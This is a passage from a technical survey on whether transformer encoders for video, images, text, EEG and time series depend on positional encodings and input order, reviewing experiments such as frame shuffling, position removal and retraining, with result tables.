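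Rahman ran the same reversal on Molmo2, whose video tokens attend in both directions. As expected from the proof, Molmo2 described the events as if the clip ran forwards. When Rahman gave the reversed frames matching positions, Molmo2 correctly described the backward events.

A model that follows the reversed frames and a model disrupted by the mismatch both give wrong answers to the original question, so a drop in accuracy alone can't distinguish them. Rahman therefore scored each answer against the labels for both the forward and reversed clips. Qwen3-VL, which uses causal attention throughout, gave the answer for the reversed clip 2.4 times as often as expected by chance, so it was evidently following the frames. The two models had each gained roughly 20 points from seeing a whole video instead of one frame, so that measure didn't reveal the difference between them.

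### What a result can mean

If removing positional encodings doesn't change a model's accuracy, the model may not use order, or the task may not require it. Rahman found that shuffling the frames lowered the accuracy of Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL by 37 points on questions about changes in something, such as its colour, but by only 1 point on questions about which action a clip shows. A null result on the action questions would therefore be very weak evidence about whether either model uses order.

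A model may also get information about order from something other than its positional encodings. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) disabled the rotary encoding in a causal language model and measured how well the main direction of variation in its vectors tracked the order of the text. That direction tracked order better without the rotary encoding than with it.

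A drop in performance doesn't by itself show which positions mattered. Shi and colleagues removed the rotary encoding from one layer of Qwen2.5-VL at a time, and removing it from the first layer lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60 points. They then shuffled the positions of the video tokens and of the question's words separately in that layer. On multiple-choice questions, shuffling the words' positions lowered that probability by 53 points, while shuffling the video's positions changed it by less than a tenth of a point. The first result is therefore not strong evidence that the model reads order in time from the encoding, because the model needed the positions to read the question. Removing all positions from an encoder that processes only video would cause a similar problem, since it would remove both the order of the frames and the layout within each frame.

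The larger difficulty is that an encoder trained with positional encodings has never processed an input without them. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas et al., 2025) calls an attention head positional if its scores depend only on the positions of the other tokens, and symbolic if they depend only on the content of those tokens. Removing positional encodings makes every head symbolic.

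Suppose a head in a video encoder has learned to attend to the previous frame, whatever that frame shows. Without positional encodings, it scores all frames equally, so in a 16-frame clip each frame gets a sixteenth of its attention. Later layers then receive an average of the whole clip instead of the previous frame, and they were never trained on such input. Their output may become useless even for tasks that need only one frame, such as recognising a swimming pool.

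### How much damage can unfamiliar positions do?

One can estimate the size of this problem by changing the positions without changing the order. Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2022) did this in *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* with 11 language models that use learned absolute positions. They numbered the words of a sentence 101, 102, 103, for example, instead of 1, 2, 3, which kept the order of the words and the distances between them the same.

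Researchers shifted the position at which sentences started and tested whether models assigned a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a similar ungrammatical one. The scores of every model family except RoBERTa fell sharply as the shift grew. More than 70% of the sentences were most probable under GPT-2 when they started at the usual position. In one example, GPT-2 completed "The capital of France is" with "Paris" when the sentence started at the usual position, but with "the" when it started ten places later.

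The OPT models, which range from 125 million to 30 billion weights, also did worse on most question-answering and classification tasks. The losses ranged from 2% to 40% with five worked examples in the prompt, and were larger without examples. Larger models had larger losses. But the effect was inconsistent. On one task, the largest OPT model did best when the text started 300 places late.

None of these losses can come from missing order, so a similar drop after removing learned absolute positions would be poor evidence that the model used order. A shift is an imperfect substitute for removal, since a zeroed position vector may be even further from what the model saw in training than a late one. Shifting also can't test rotary and relative encodings, which are unaffected when every position moves by the same amount.

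Brief retraining gives another estimate for rotary encodings. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) removed the rotary encoding from trained language models and continued training briefly, a method they call DroPE. In one experiment, they trained a model of about 500 million weights for 16,000 steps and varied when they removed the encoding. The table shows the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

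| Positions dropped | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Before training | 23.77 |
| After 8,000 steps | 22.42 |
| After 14,000 steps | 21.73 |
| Never | 21.72 |

The model whose positional encodings were removed after 14,000 steps ended up as good as the one that kept them. A second experiment removed them from SmolLM, a 360-million-parameter model already trained on 600 billion tokens. Training on fewer than 5 billion more tokens, 0.8% of the original amount, restored over 95% of its performance on six benchmarks. With 120 billion more tokens, SmolLM did slightly better than it had before the removal, but by then it had received a fifth more training.

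These models use causal attention, so the retraining may have taught them to infer order from the causal mask. A bidirectional encoder has no causal mask, so if it recovered on a task after brief retraining without positional encodings, either the task didn't need order or the tokens' contents supplied it.

An encoder pretrained without positional encodings may score low partly because it learns more slowly. All four models trained for the same number of steps, yet the one that never had positional encodings had the worst perplexity. Gelberg and colleagues prove that without these encodings, attention patterns such as "attend to the previous token" develop slowly early in training.

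### Separating lost order from damage

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), which edits image encoders without retraining them, notes that a trained linear classifier can compensate for small shifts in the representation, so fitting a new probe removes part of the problem. But a new probe can't correct attention errors inside the encoder, and even training the whole network may not be enough. When Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned models on shifted positions and tested them on the same shift, the models still did worse than with ordinary positions.

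Briefly retraining the encoder without positional encodings helps it adapt to their absence, but the encoder is then no longer frozen, and the score describes the retrained version. This test also needs a comparison encoder that had the same extra training with positional encodings. Someone who pretrains their own encoder can prepare it for the test. *SHAPE* (2021) shifts absolute positions at random during training, so that the encoder has seen shifted inputs before. One could similarly leave out the positional encodings in some training examples.

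A matched control damages the encoder about as much but leaves order intact. With learned absolute positions, the shift can serve as such a control. A second task that doesn't need order helps too, because removing positions should do little extra harm there. A hypothetical experiment with new probes might give these accuracies:

| Task | Intact | Matched damage | Positions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
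| Door or window? | 80% | 72% | 71% |
| Opening or closing? | 80% | 70% | 52% |

Removing positional encodings lowers the score on the second task by 28 points. The matched-damage control accounts for 10 of those points, and the remaining 18 plausibly reflect the loss of order. On the first task, the score drops by 9 points, and only 1 remains after subtracting the control's effect. This subtraction assumes that the control is about as unfamiliar to the encoder as the removal, which is hard to verify.

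Distinguishing opening from closing is a positive control, a task known to need order. If removing positional encodings had no effect on this task, either order would be reaching the probe by another route or the clips would contain another cue to the answer. A null result on a new task is informative only if the same removal lowers the score on a positive control.

### Adding positions only in the probe

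In *Order Matters*, Ponbagavathi and Roitberg (2025) built a set of tasks that can serve as positive controls. They identified 27 pairs of nearly symmetric actions, such as picking up and putting down a tool, in three datasets of people working with robots, assembling furniture and sitting in cars. They ran a frozen image encoder, DINOv2, on each frame separately and trained small attention probes on its outputs. The encoder has no information about time, so any use of order has to come from the probe.

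| Probe on DINOv2 | HRI-30 (robots) | IKEA-ASM (furniture) | Drive&Act (cars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention, no frame positions | 76.2% | 60.8% | 71.2% |
| The same with frame positions | 84.7% | 71.6% | 77.1% |
| Full method | 87.0% | 76.3% | 78.4% |

The full method, STEP, also has a class token shared by all frames. When Ponbagavathi and Roitberg reversed the frames at test time, STEP's accuracy on HRI-30 fell from 87.0% to 42.3%. This drop is desirable because a probe that uses order should classify a reversed pick-up as a put-down. Reversal didn't affect an attentive probe without frame positions, as the equivariance proof implies.

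However, the gains measure the need for order only roughly. On HRI-30, STEP beat the self-attention probe without positions by only 7.9 points on the nearly symmetric actions, but by 16.8 points on the others. Frame positions may help in ways that have little to do with telling an action from its reverse, and the shared class token may account for part of the gain.

The actions are also less symmetric than they sound. If the two actions in each pair consisted of the same frames in opposite order and were equally common, a probe without positions could identify the pair but would have to guess between its members, so it would be right at most about half the time. On HRI-30, the self-attention probe without positions correctly identified 74.3% of the nearly symmetric actions, so single frames must often reveal the direction. Luan and colleagues' paired clips of objects speeding up and slowing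 down come closer to requiring order.

*STAMP* (2025) added positional encodings in a small trained module on top of ready-made representations of brain recordings. Leaving them out gave the worst result on all four datasets. The versions with them had slightly more trainable weights (up to 0.74 million, versus 0.71 million without), and *STAMP* suggests that the added flexibility also helped.

### Stripping positions from frozen image encoders

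Few studies seem to have removed positional encodings from a frozen encoder, and apparently none has combined this with a new probe on a task about time. In the clearest example, which concerns space, Mannes and colleagues not only edited the positional features described earlier but also removed the positional encodings from four image encoders with additive positions and four with rotary ones. They set the additive vectors to zero and replaced the rotations with the identity, which has the same effect as giving every patch the same index.

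They again shuffled the patches' contents and measured spatial structure with a rank correlation, which is 1 if nearer patches always have more similar vectors and 0 if distance makes no difference. When they removed the positional encodings, the correlation was below 0.03 in every layer of both kinds of encoder. In the rotary encoders, linear probes for a patch's row and column had no other source of position to use, and their accuracy also fell to chance, which is 7.1% for 14 rows.

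A rotary encoder of the larger size tested has 32 rotations in each attention head, half for rows and half for columns. Removing the row rotations reduced the row probe's accuracy to chance in all four rotary encoders and left the column probe within 7 points of its usual accuracy. Removing the column rotations did the reverse. As a matched control, removing 16 random rotations in two of the encoders reduced neither probe to chance, so the loss of row information was specific to the row rotations.

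A ninth encoder uses both additive and rotary positions. Turning off its rotations lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 80.5% to 37.4%, yet a linear probe identified a patch's exact position slightly better than before, at 88.6% accuracy, up from 85.1%. The additive vectors still supplied position information, but they didn't make up for the missing rotations.

Mannes and colleagues used the model's own classifier without refitting it, so the 43-point drop combines the loss of usable positions with the effect of unfamiliar attention scores in all 12 layers. The drop does not by itself establish that the encoder uses position heavily and needs it in rotary form. A new linear classifier trained on the altered vectors would show how much information about the objects survived, and brief retraining would show how much of the damage was repairable.

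Another of their experiments does help separate the two explanations. In three rotary classifiers, they turned off the rotations in the first six layers and then also in one attention head of the last six, trying each head in turn. Accuracy fell most, by 4.3, 7.6 and 5.7 points, when they turned off the rotations in the head that did most to rebuild the spatial structure. Giving that head the rotations of shuffled positions lowered accuracy by a similar amount, between 3.5 and 6.2 points. Shuffled positions use the same angles that the head received in training but assign them to the wrong patches, so the drop doesn't seem to depend on the rotations being absent. With the early rotations left on, removing the same head's rotations lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.2 points, because other parts of the network could supply position.

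## What happened when positions were removed in images, text and time series?

Removing positions from a trained encoder can lower its scores simply because the input is unfamiliar. Pretraining without positions avoids this problem, and the resulting encoder sometimes does almost as well as one with positions.

### Images

For MoCo v3, Chen and colleagues pretrained the same vision transformer with sine-cosine position encodings, with learned ones and with none, then fitted a linear probe to each frozen encoder. The probes scored 76.5%, 76.1% and 74.9% on ImageNet, so leaving out positions lowered the score by at most 1.6 points. The drop is small but probably real, since repeating a run often changed the score by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. For comparison, removing one of the extra networks that MoCo v3 uses only during pretraining lowered the score by 1.0 point.

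Chen and colleagues find this result encouraging because it shows that an encoder can learn strong representations from an unordered set of patches, much as a bag of words can reveal the topic of a text. They also see a weakness, since the encoder that did receive positions seems to have made poor use of them, so an object's pose contributes little to its representation.

A third reading is that ImageNet's categories rarely depend on layout, and the probe score can't distinguish it from the other two. Each patch of 16 by 16 pixels also keeps its internal arrangement, so it can still show fur or an eye when its position in the picture is unknown. The training task may also matter. MoCo v3 matches two crops of the same image, and a dog's head may be in the corner of one and the centre of the other, so the loss does little to reward recording where in the crop a patch was.

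An encoder without positional encodings can still predict where patches belong in an image. Zhai, Jaitly and colleagues (2022) made this the pretraining task in *Position Prediction as an Effective Pretraining Strategy*. They removed all positional encodings and trained a vision transformer to assign each patch of an ImageNet picture to one of 196 positions. The network did this almost perfectly when every patch could attend to all the others, so they made the task harder by letting patches attend only to a random subset, which for ImageNet was a quarter of them.

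This is compatible with permutation equivariance. If someone shuffles the patches, the network gives each one the same vector as before. That vector can still encode the patch's place in the original picture, but not its place in the shuffled input. The method worked less well for speech, where Zhai and colleagues had to supply some positions because a single short frame of sound indicates too little about where it belongs.

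They then fine-tuned the networks, with or without newly added position vectors, and compared them with networks trained from scratch. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

| | With position vectors | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 73.4% | 64.6% |
| Pretrained on position prediction | 84.0% | 82.6% |

Without positions, accuracy was 8.8 points lower when the network was trained from scratch but only 1.4 points lower after pretraining, perhaps because the pretrained network had learned to infer layout from content. On Tiny ImageNet, however, the network trained from scratch did better without positions (60.0%) than with them (57.6%). All of these scores come from fine-tuning. Zhai and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for linear probing because it doesn't encourage patches of the same image to have similar vectors.

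Positional information in a representation can interfere with some tasks. Materials scientists often label a few spots in a microscope image and train a classifier to label the rest. If the encoder's vectors contain position, the classifier may learn that pores are on the left instead of what they look like. Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026), in *What DINO Saw*, measured this bias with linear probes. For each image, they trained a probe on about 2.5% of the patches to predict their coordinates and tested it on the others. In the table, a score of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average position.

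| Encoder | Pretraining | Positional encoding | Microscope images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Self-supervised | Rotary | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | Learned | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| MAE | Self-supervised | Learned | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| CLIP | With captions | Learned | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Vision transformer | With class labels | Learned | 0.07 | −0.05 |

Random noise has no top or bottom, so the high scores in the last column must come from the encoders themselves. DINOv3 has the strongest bias, even though its rotary encoding gives attention only the distances between patches. Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a single attention layer to output coordinates from a fixed random input. The layer succeeded with rotary encoding but failed with no encoding and with ALiBi, which lowers the attention score between two tokens in proportion to the distance between them.

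They therefore set DINOv2's learned position vectors to zero, added ALiBi, and retrained the network to reproduce the original DINOv2's outputs. The coordinate score on microscope images fell from 0.86 to −0.06. For comparison, they retrained another copy the same way but with no positions at all. Linear probes that labelled objects in everyday photographs did about as well on both retrained versions as on the original.

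Positions evidently weren't essential for those photographs, but the encoder had been retrained to imitate vectors that DINOv2 had computed with positions, so the result doesn't show what the frozen DINOv2 would compute without them. The retrained networks also had trouble with large objects. When Pawlowsky and colleagues enlarged an image from 518 to 1,246 pixels a side, the networks' vectors depended more on local colour and texture and less on which object a patch belonged to. This problem was worse in the version without positions than in the one with ALiBi.

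### Text

Removing positions before pretraining did far more damage to a language model. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (Sinha, Jia and colleagues, 2021) compared separately pretrained versions of RoBERTa, a model with 125 million weights that learns by filling in hidden words. One version had no positional encodings. Another kept them but learned from text with the words of each sentence shuffled. Sinha and colleagues then fine-tuned every version on ordinary text.

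| Pretraining | Sentiment | Inference | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural order | 93.8% | 86.1% | 94.5% |
| Shuffled sentences | 90.4% | 82.6% | 89.7% |
| Natural order, no positions | 83.2% | 63.4% | 57.2% |
| None (random weights) | 82.0% | 65.7% | 56.6% |

The paraphrase task, PAWS, contains pairs such as "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog", which have the same words but different meanings. Even on PAWS, pretraining on shuffled text lowered the score by less than 5 points. The average drop across the tasks scored by accuracy was 3.3 points. The model without positional encodings did little better than one with no pretraining.

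The equivariance proof suggests one reason for the difference. RoBERTa replaces most of the words it has to predict with the same mask token. Without positions, these tokens have identical inputs and therefore identical outputs, so the model makes the same prediction for every masked word in a passage. Positional encodings let it make different predictions, and they remain useful in shuffled text because each word is still near the other words of its sentence. MoCo v3 has no masked patches to tell apart, which may be why it lost so little.

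Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations for the success of shuffled pretraining. The tasks might not require word order, or the models might learn what they need about order during fine-tuning. To test these explanations, they also shuffled the fine-tuning text and then evaluated the models on ordinary text. Accuracy hardly changed on two tasks, one of which was recognising duplicate questions, but fell noticeably on the others, especially PAWS. The first explanation therefore seems right for those two tasks, and the second for the others.

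Some tests without fine-tuning showed larger differences. Probes on the frozen encoders identified the tense of a sentence equally well after natural and shuffled pretraining (87.8% and 87.9%), but scored 81.8% and 58.4% at detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Sinha and colleagues also tested the models' predictions without a probe, by checking whether they ranked the correct singular or plural form of a verb above the incorrect one. The model pretrained on natural text did so 91.2% of the time and the one pretrained on shuffled text 59.0%, where guessing gives 50%.

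In their reply, *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) argued that the shuffled text still contained information about order. They identified three ways this information could have got in.

The timing of the shuffle mattered most. RoBERTa splits rare words into pieces, so "unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able". Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before this step, which kept each word's pieces together and in order, so the model could learn that neighbouring positions belong together. When Ravishankar and colleagues trained small models on text shuffled after the splitting, the position vectors had much less structure.

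Short sentences were another source, because four or five words have so few possible orders that a random shuffle often leaves some of the original neighbours together. The last source was sentence length. Some words, such as "thank", are more common in short sentences, so the words in a passage give some indication of where its sentences end. Ravishankar and colleagues tested this with artificial text made of randomly drawn words. The position vectors had no structure when all sentences used the same set of words, but had some when short and long sentences used different sets.

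Linear probes were also trained on the frozen models to predict which of two words came first in an ordinary sentence. The probes were right 80.4% of the time after natural pretraining, 71.8% after shuffled pretraining and 50.2% without positions. These scores are limited evidence that the models learned about word order in pretraining, because the position vectors are part of the input and a randomly initialised model that had them might also have scored well. The comparison didn't include such a model.

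The results on harder tasks are more convincing. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", where the answer depends on who did the explaining. Accuracy was 62.9% after natural pretraining, 55.7% after shuffled pretraining and 52.7% without positions. On the tasks that depend most on context, scores averaged 8.1 points lower after shuffled pretraining than after natural pretraining, even though the models were fine-tuned on text in natural order. Fine-tuning evidently doesn't always compensate for the lack of natural word order in pretraining.

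Adding positions at transfer time didn't help Ravishankar and colleagues' model either. When they added new position vectors to the model without positions and fine-tuned it on five tasks, only one score improved, and random noise improved that score too. Zhai and colleagues' image networks gained from position vectors added at this stage, but they had already learned to work out layout from content.

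Word order is also partly redundant. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) used a trained language model to find the most likely order for a shuffled sentence. Shuffling the inputs lowered scores on nearly all the tasks in GLUE, the collection Sinha and colleagues had used, but rearranging the words into their most likely order removed most of the loss. So a small loss on GLUE is not strong evidence that a model ignores order. Sinha and colleagues point out that the most likely order isn't always the true one. A model that relied on it would misread sentences that report something unusual.

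*Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) later tested the same models on word analogies and found a similar pattern. The model without positions did much worse, while the models trained on shuffled text differed only slightly from one another. These models are small by current standards and use bidirectional attention, whereas most language models now use causal attention, which makes order available without any positional encoding. The size of these losses is therefore a poor guide to how much current models would lose.

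### Brain signals

Recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG) have positions in space, where each electrode sits on the scalp, and in time. *Benchmarking Positional Encoding Strategies for Transformer-Based EEG Foundation Models* varied the encodings of both together, before pretraining, and tested the resulting encoders on two tasks. The first was to identify whether each of 109 people was imagining moving their left fist, right fist, both fists or both feet, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The second was to identify which of nine emotional states a film clip was meant to evoke in 123 viewers, where guessing would be right 11% of the time. The table gives accuracy averaged over the classes.

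| Positional encoding | Movement, linear probe | Movement, fine-tuned | Emotion, linear probe | Emotion, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 59.7% | 41.0% | 49.8% |
| Computed from neighbouring patches | 49.9% | 61.7% | 42.1% | 50.1% |
| Electrode angles | 51.1% | 60.1% | 38.8% | 48.2% |
| Electrode angles, learned projection | 48.4% | 59.8% | 34.7% | 49.5% |
| Learned | – | 60.0% | – | 51.2% |

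Learned positions have no probe scores because the test recordings used different sets of electrodes, so the encoder had to learn new position vectors for them.

Under linear probing, the version without positions was the weakest for imagined movement, but for emotion it beat both versions that used electrode angles, so an unhelpful positional encoding can be worse than none. The paper nevertheless describes the version without positions as consistently the weakest under linear probing. After fine-tuning, it scored at most 2.0 points below the best alternative.

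Even these small differences are uncertain. Each score is an average over five training runs, but all five used the same split of people into training and test groups. The test group had only about 16 people for imagined movement and 18 for emotion, so a different split might change the ranking.

Removing positional encodings also left the encoder, CBraMod, with some information about structure. CBraMod handles space and time in separate attention steps, so a patch attends to other electrodes at the same moment in one step and to other moments at the same electrode in the other. Without positional encodings, the network can still use which patches share an electrode or a moment, but not which electrode it is or which moment came first. Masked patches can therefore receive different predictions, unlike the masked words in RoBERTa, which may help explain why the loss was so much smaller. Each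 imagined movement also lasted only four seconds, cut into four patches per electrode, so the task probably depends more on electrode location than on order in time.

*STAMP*, where leaving out positions always gave the worst result, used the same set of imagined movements as one of its datasets. It adds positions in a trained module called an adapter, not in the frozen encoder. The encoder, a general time-series model called MOMENT, processes one second from one electrode at a time, so its vectors contain nothing about how that second relates to other seconds or electrodes. A classifier on the average of these vectors scored close to chance. Only the adapter can use location or order, whereas CBraMod can learn such relations during pretraining.

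But the loss in *STAMP* doesn't measure the value of order either. The adapter combines the vectors using learned weights specific to each electrode and second, so it can tell electrodes and seconds apart even without positional encodings. Earlier work with this kind of module had found that it didn't need positional encodings for this reason. Besides adding trainable weights, the position vectors may have helped by making location easier to use.

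### Forecasting

Several studies have found that transformer-based forecasting models make little use of order, even though forecasting seems to be the clearest case of a task that needs it. For example, the histories 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, 3, 2, 1 contain the same values but suggest different futures. *You May Not Need Order in Time Series Forecasting* (2019) proposed training transformers on time steps drawn at random from the history, on the grounds that the models could still make reasonable predictions.

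Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, compared five transformers built for forecasting with a single linear layer,

$$\hat{x}=Wx,$$

where $x$ contains the last $L$ values of a series, $\hat{x}$ contains the next $T$ values, and $W$ is a table of $T\times L$ learned weights. Each weight belongs to a particular step in the past, so shuffling the history would pair the weights with the wrong values. They also included a forecast that simply repeats the last value. The table shows mean squared errors for forecasts of 96 steps, with FEDformer as the strongest of the transformers.

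| Dataset | Linear layer | FEDformer | Repeat last value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 0.140 | 0.193 | 1.588 |
| Road traffic | 0.410 | 0.587 | 2.723 |
| Weather | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.259 |
| Exchange rates | 0.082 | 0.148 | 0.081 |

The linear layer beat FEDformer on all four datasets. Most of the transformers did no better with a longer history and sometimes did worse, which suggests that they couldn't use the extra information. Zeng and colleagues also studied how input order and positional encodings affected the models. They concluded that transformers' ability to model time had been exaggerated, at least on the existing benchmarks.

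Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, examined three forecasters built around a pretrained language model, either GPT-2 or LLaMA. Researchers build such systems because a model trained on sequences of words may have learned something about sequences in general. Tan and colleagues shuffled the input series, leaving the positional encodings in place, and reported no appreciable change in performance. They found no evidence that what the language models had learned about sequences in text carried over to time series.

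They also removed the language model, or replaced it with a single attention layer or transformer block, and trained the rest of the system as before. Across 13 datasets and two error measures, at least one of these three simpler versions beat the original in all 26 comparisons for one forecaster, 22 for another and 19 for the third. Taking the best of three versions favours the simpler ones somewhat, but the language model added little.

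These systems have other sources of order besides positional encodings. In Time-LLM, one of the three, the last step joins the output vectors end to end and applies a linear layer with separate weights for each place in the series. Removing the positional encodings would leave that layer intact, so shuffling the values is the better test. For the same reason, a forecaster may lose no accuracy when its input embeddings are removed. *Are Data Embeddings effective in time series forecasting?* (2025) found that removing the embedding layers from many recent models did not reduce their accuracy and often improved it. Those layers can also transform the values and add calendar information, so the result isn't specific to order.

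Whether a task needs order depends on the dataset. For exchange rates, repeating the last value did as well as the linear layer at 96 steps and much better than FEDformer. This requires knowing which value is most recent, but not the order of the earlier ones. Electricity use and traffic follow daily cycles. On those datasets, repeating the last value did very badly, while the linear layer, which has a separate weight for each past step, did well. A transformer that is insensitive to shuffling on them probably isn't using information that would help it.

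None of these studies measured how accurate a forecaster can be without access to order. One could estimate this by sorting each history from smallest to largest before training the linear layer, which keeps every value but discards the order. If the error barely rose, one could learn nothing about a forecaster from its insensitivity to shuffling on that dataset. Forecasting scores are also a poor way to judge pretrained encoders, since frozen encoders with random weights often forecast just as well.

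## Do frozen video encoders depend on the order of frames?

Researchers have mostly tested video encoders by disturbing the frames and leaving the positional encodings unchanged. They shuffle a clip, play it backwards or repeat a single frame, and measure how far a probe's score falls. A drop shows that the predictions depended on something the disturbance changed, which isn't always order.

### Frames encoded one at a time

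No experiment is needed to show that an attentive probe without frame positions can't detect the order of frames if an image encoder processes each frame separately. Suppose the encoder's vectors record exactly how far a door is open. A clip of the door opening gives 10, 40 and 80 degrees, and the same clip played backwards gives 80, 40 and 10. The probe computes the same weighted sum for both clips, so it can't tell opening from closing.

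In real clips, single frames sometimes reveal the direction, as the HRI-30 scores suggested. Ponbagavathi and Roitberg also report accuracy for individual actions in Drive&Act, the dataset of people in cars. The table compares an attentive probe that has no frame positions with STEP, which has them.

| Action | Attentive probe, no frame positions | STEP |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the door from inside | 19% | 75% |
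| Closing the door from inside | 94% | 82% |
| Opening a bottle | 68% | 76% |
| Closing a bottle | 17% | 46% |
| Entering the car | 94% | 100% |
| Leaving the car | 100% | 100% |

For the door seen from inside, the probe without positions labelled 56% of the opening clips as closing. Its average accuracy on opening and closing was 57%, little better than choosing between them at random. The same probe almost never confused entering the car with leaving it, so those actions must look different in single frames. STEP didn't improve accuracy on every action. On putting on sunglasses, it was 56% accurate, compared with 84% for the simpler probe.

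V-JEPA 2 and similar encoders process the frames together, so a probe may be able to use frame order even without positional encodings of its own, but whether it does has to be tested by experiment.

### Shuffled frames in a test of physics

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment on six frozen models. Five are encoders from the V-JEPA and VideoMAE families, and the sixth, LTX-Video, generates videos by gradually removing noise. The task was to judge whether the events in a clip were physically possible.

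They used two datasets, IntPhys2 and MVP (Minimal Video Pairs). Each IntPhys2 scene has two possible clips and two impossible ones, where an object might vanish or pass through another. A scene counts as correct only if the probe scores both possible clips higher than both impossible ones, which would happen by chance one time in six. MVP contains pairs of similar videos with opposite answers, and a pair counts as correct only if the probe labels both videos correctly. Guessing separately for each video would succeed on 25% of pairs, while giving both videos the same answer always fails.

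Punzo and colleagues trained three kinds of probe at four depths in each network. The linear probe and the MLP, a small nonlinear network, received the average of all the token vectors. The attentive probe received the individual token vectors and had one self-attention layer and one cross-attention layer. All clips from one scene or pair were kept in the same part of the data split, and the test set had 51 scenes and 989 pairs. The table gives the average score over three training runs at the best depth.

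| Model | IntPhys2, linear | IntPhys2, MLP | IntPhys2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, MLP | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4% | 45.8% | 64.7% | 47.5% | 87.7% | 95.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6% | 54.2% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 86.3% | 94.4% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 36.6% | 39.9% | 58.8% | 43.2% | 71.9% | 92.5% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 35.3% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 64.7% | 91.9% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 51.0% | 47.7% | 58.8% | 36.0% | 66.4% | 89.9% |
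| LTX-Video | 49.7% | 45.1% | 48.4% | 50.2% | 68.6% | 83.0% |

On MVP, the choice of probe affected scores far more than the choice of encoder. A linear probe could use only a small part of the information that the other two probes could. Larger versions of an encoder didn't score consistently higher, and most differences between V-JEPA and VideoMAE encoders of the same size were not statistically significant.

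Since the attentive probe is powerful, Punzo and colleagues tested whether it could score well even if the vectors had no real link to the labels. They shuffled the training labels within each scene or pair and retrained the probe. It scored between 7.8% and 19.6% on IntPhys2 and between 8.8% and 17.0% on MVP, so capacity alone doesn't explain the original scores. Like other shuffled-label controls, this one can't measure how much pretraining contributed.

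Two further controls changed the clips at test time but not the probes. One shuffled the frames before encoding, and the other repeated one randomly chosen frame for the length of the clip. The next table shows how many percentage points each probe lost or gained from shuffling. The results come from a single training run.

| Model | IntPhys2, linear | IntPhys2, MLP | IntPhys2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, MLP | MVP, attentive |
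|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | −29.4 | −25.5 | −27.5 | −14.0 | −48.3 | −23.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | −9.8 | −33.3 | −23.5 | −17.6 | −46.3 | −29.6 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.0 | −9.8 | 0.0 | −15.0 | −34.8 | −13.8 |
| VideoMAE | −15.7 | −21.6 | −23.5 | −8.1 | −25.3 | −22.2 |
| VideoMAEv2 | −25.5 | −33.3 | −15.7 | −9.6 | −29.2 | −34.4 |
| LTX-Video | −29.4 | −31.4 | −25.5 | −26.0 | −39.5 | −49.2 |

Shuffling the frames reduced the linear probes' accuracy on MVP less than the MLPs', mainly because the linear probes were less accurate to begin with. After shuffling, the linear probes scored between 24.6% and 34.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the MLPs scored between 29.3% and 40.4%.

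Repeating a single frame lowered accuracy more. On MVP, every probe fell below 25%, and the MLP on V-JEPA fell from 87.3% to zero. A probe with no useful information can score zero because the two videos in a pair look alike, so a still frame from each tends to get the same answer, and such a pair always counts as wrong. The control shows that one frame isn't enough to solve the task.

The shuffling result on MVP is harder to interpret, because shuffling can change the correct answer. If a ball rolls smoothly across a table, shuffling the frames makes it jump back and forth, which is physically impossible. A probe that uses order well should classify both videos in the pair as impossible, and the pair counts as wrong. The large drops are good evidence that the predictions depend on how the frames are arranged, but they don't show how much of the original score required the correct order,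 since a probe retrained on shuffled clips might do much better.

IntPhys2 is less susceptible to this problem because its score depends only on how the four clips in a scene rank by plausibility. If shuffling makes all four look equally less plausible, their ranking stays the same. This may be one reason V-JEPA 2.1 lost no points on IntPhys2 but lost 15.0 on MVP with a linear probe.

### Why an average can depend on order

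The linear and MLP probes received only an average over all tokens. But Punzo and colleagues note that the encoder combines information across tokens before the averaging. With positional encodings, moving a frame can therefore change the average, as in the earlier two-token example.

Shuffling frames can also change the tokens themselves. In the V-JEPA and VideoMAE models, each token covers two frames. Suppose a ball is at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four frames, and each token records only how far the ball moves between its two frames. The original clip gives movements of +1 and +1, which average +1. If shuffling puts the frames in the order 3, 1, 4, 2, the movements become −2 and −2, which average −2. The average changes even though no positional encodings are used.

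A drop after frame shuffling therefore doesn't show that an encoder relies on its positional encodings. Shuffling whole tokens, as Rahman also did, would be a more specific test.

### How much does a change of zero show?

V-JEPA 2.1's linear probe scored 35.29% on IntPhys2 before and after the frames were shuffled. Punzo and colleagues suggest that the probe can reach this score using information from several frames, regardless of their order. That may be right, but the test is too small to establish it.

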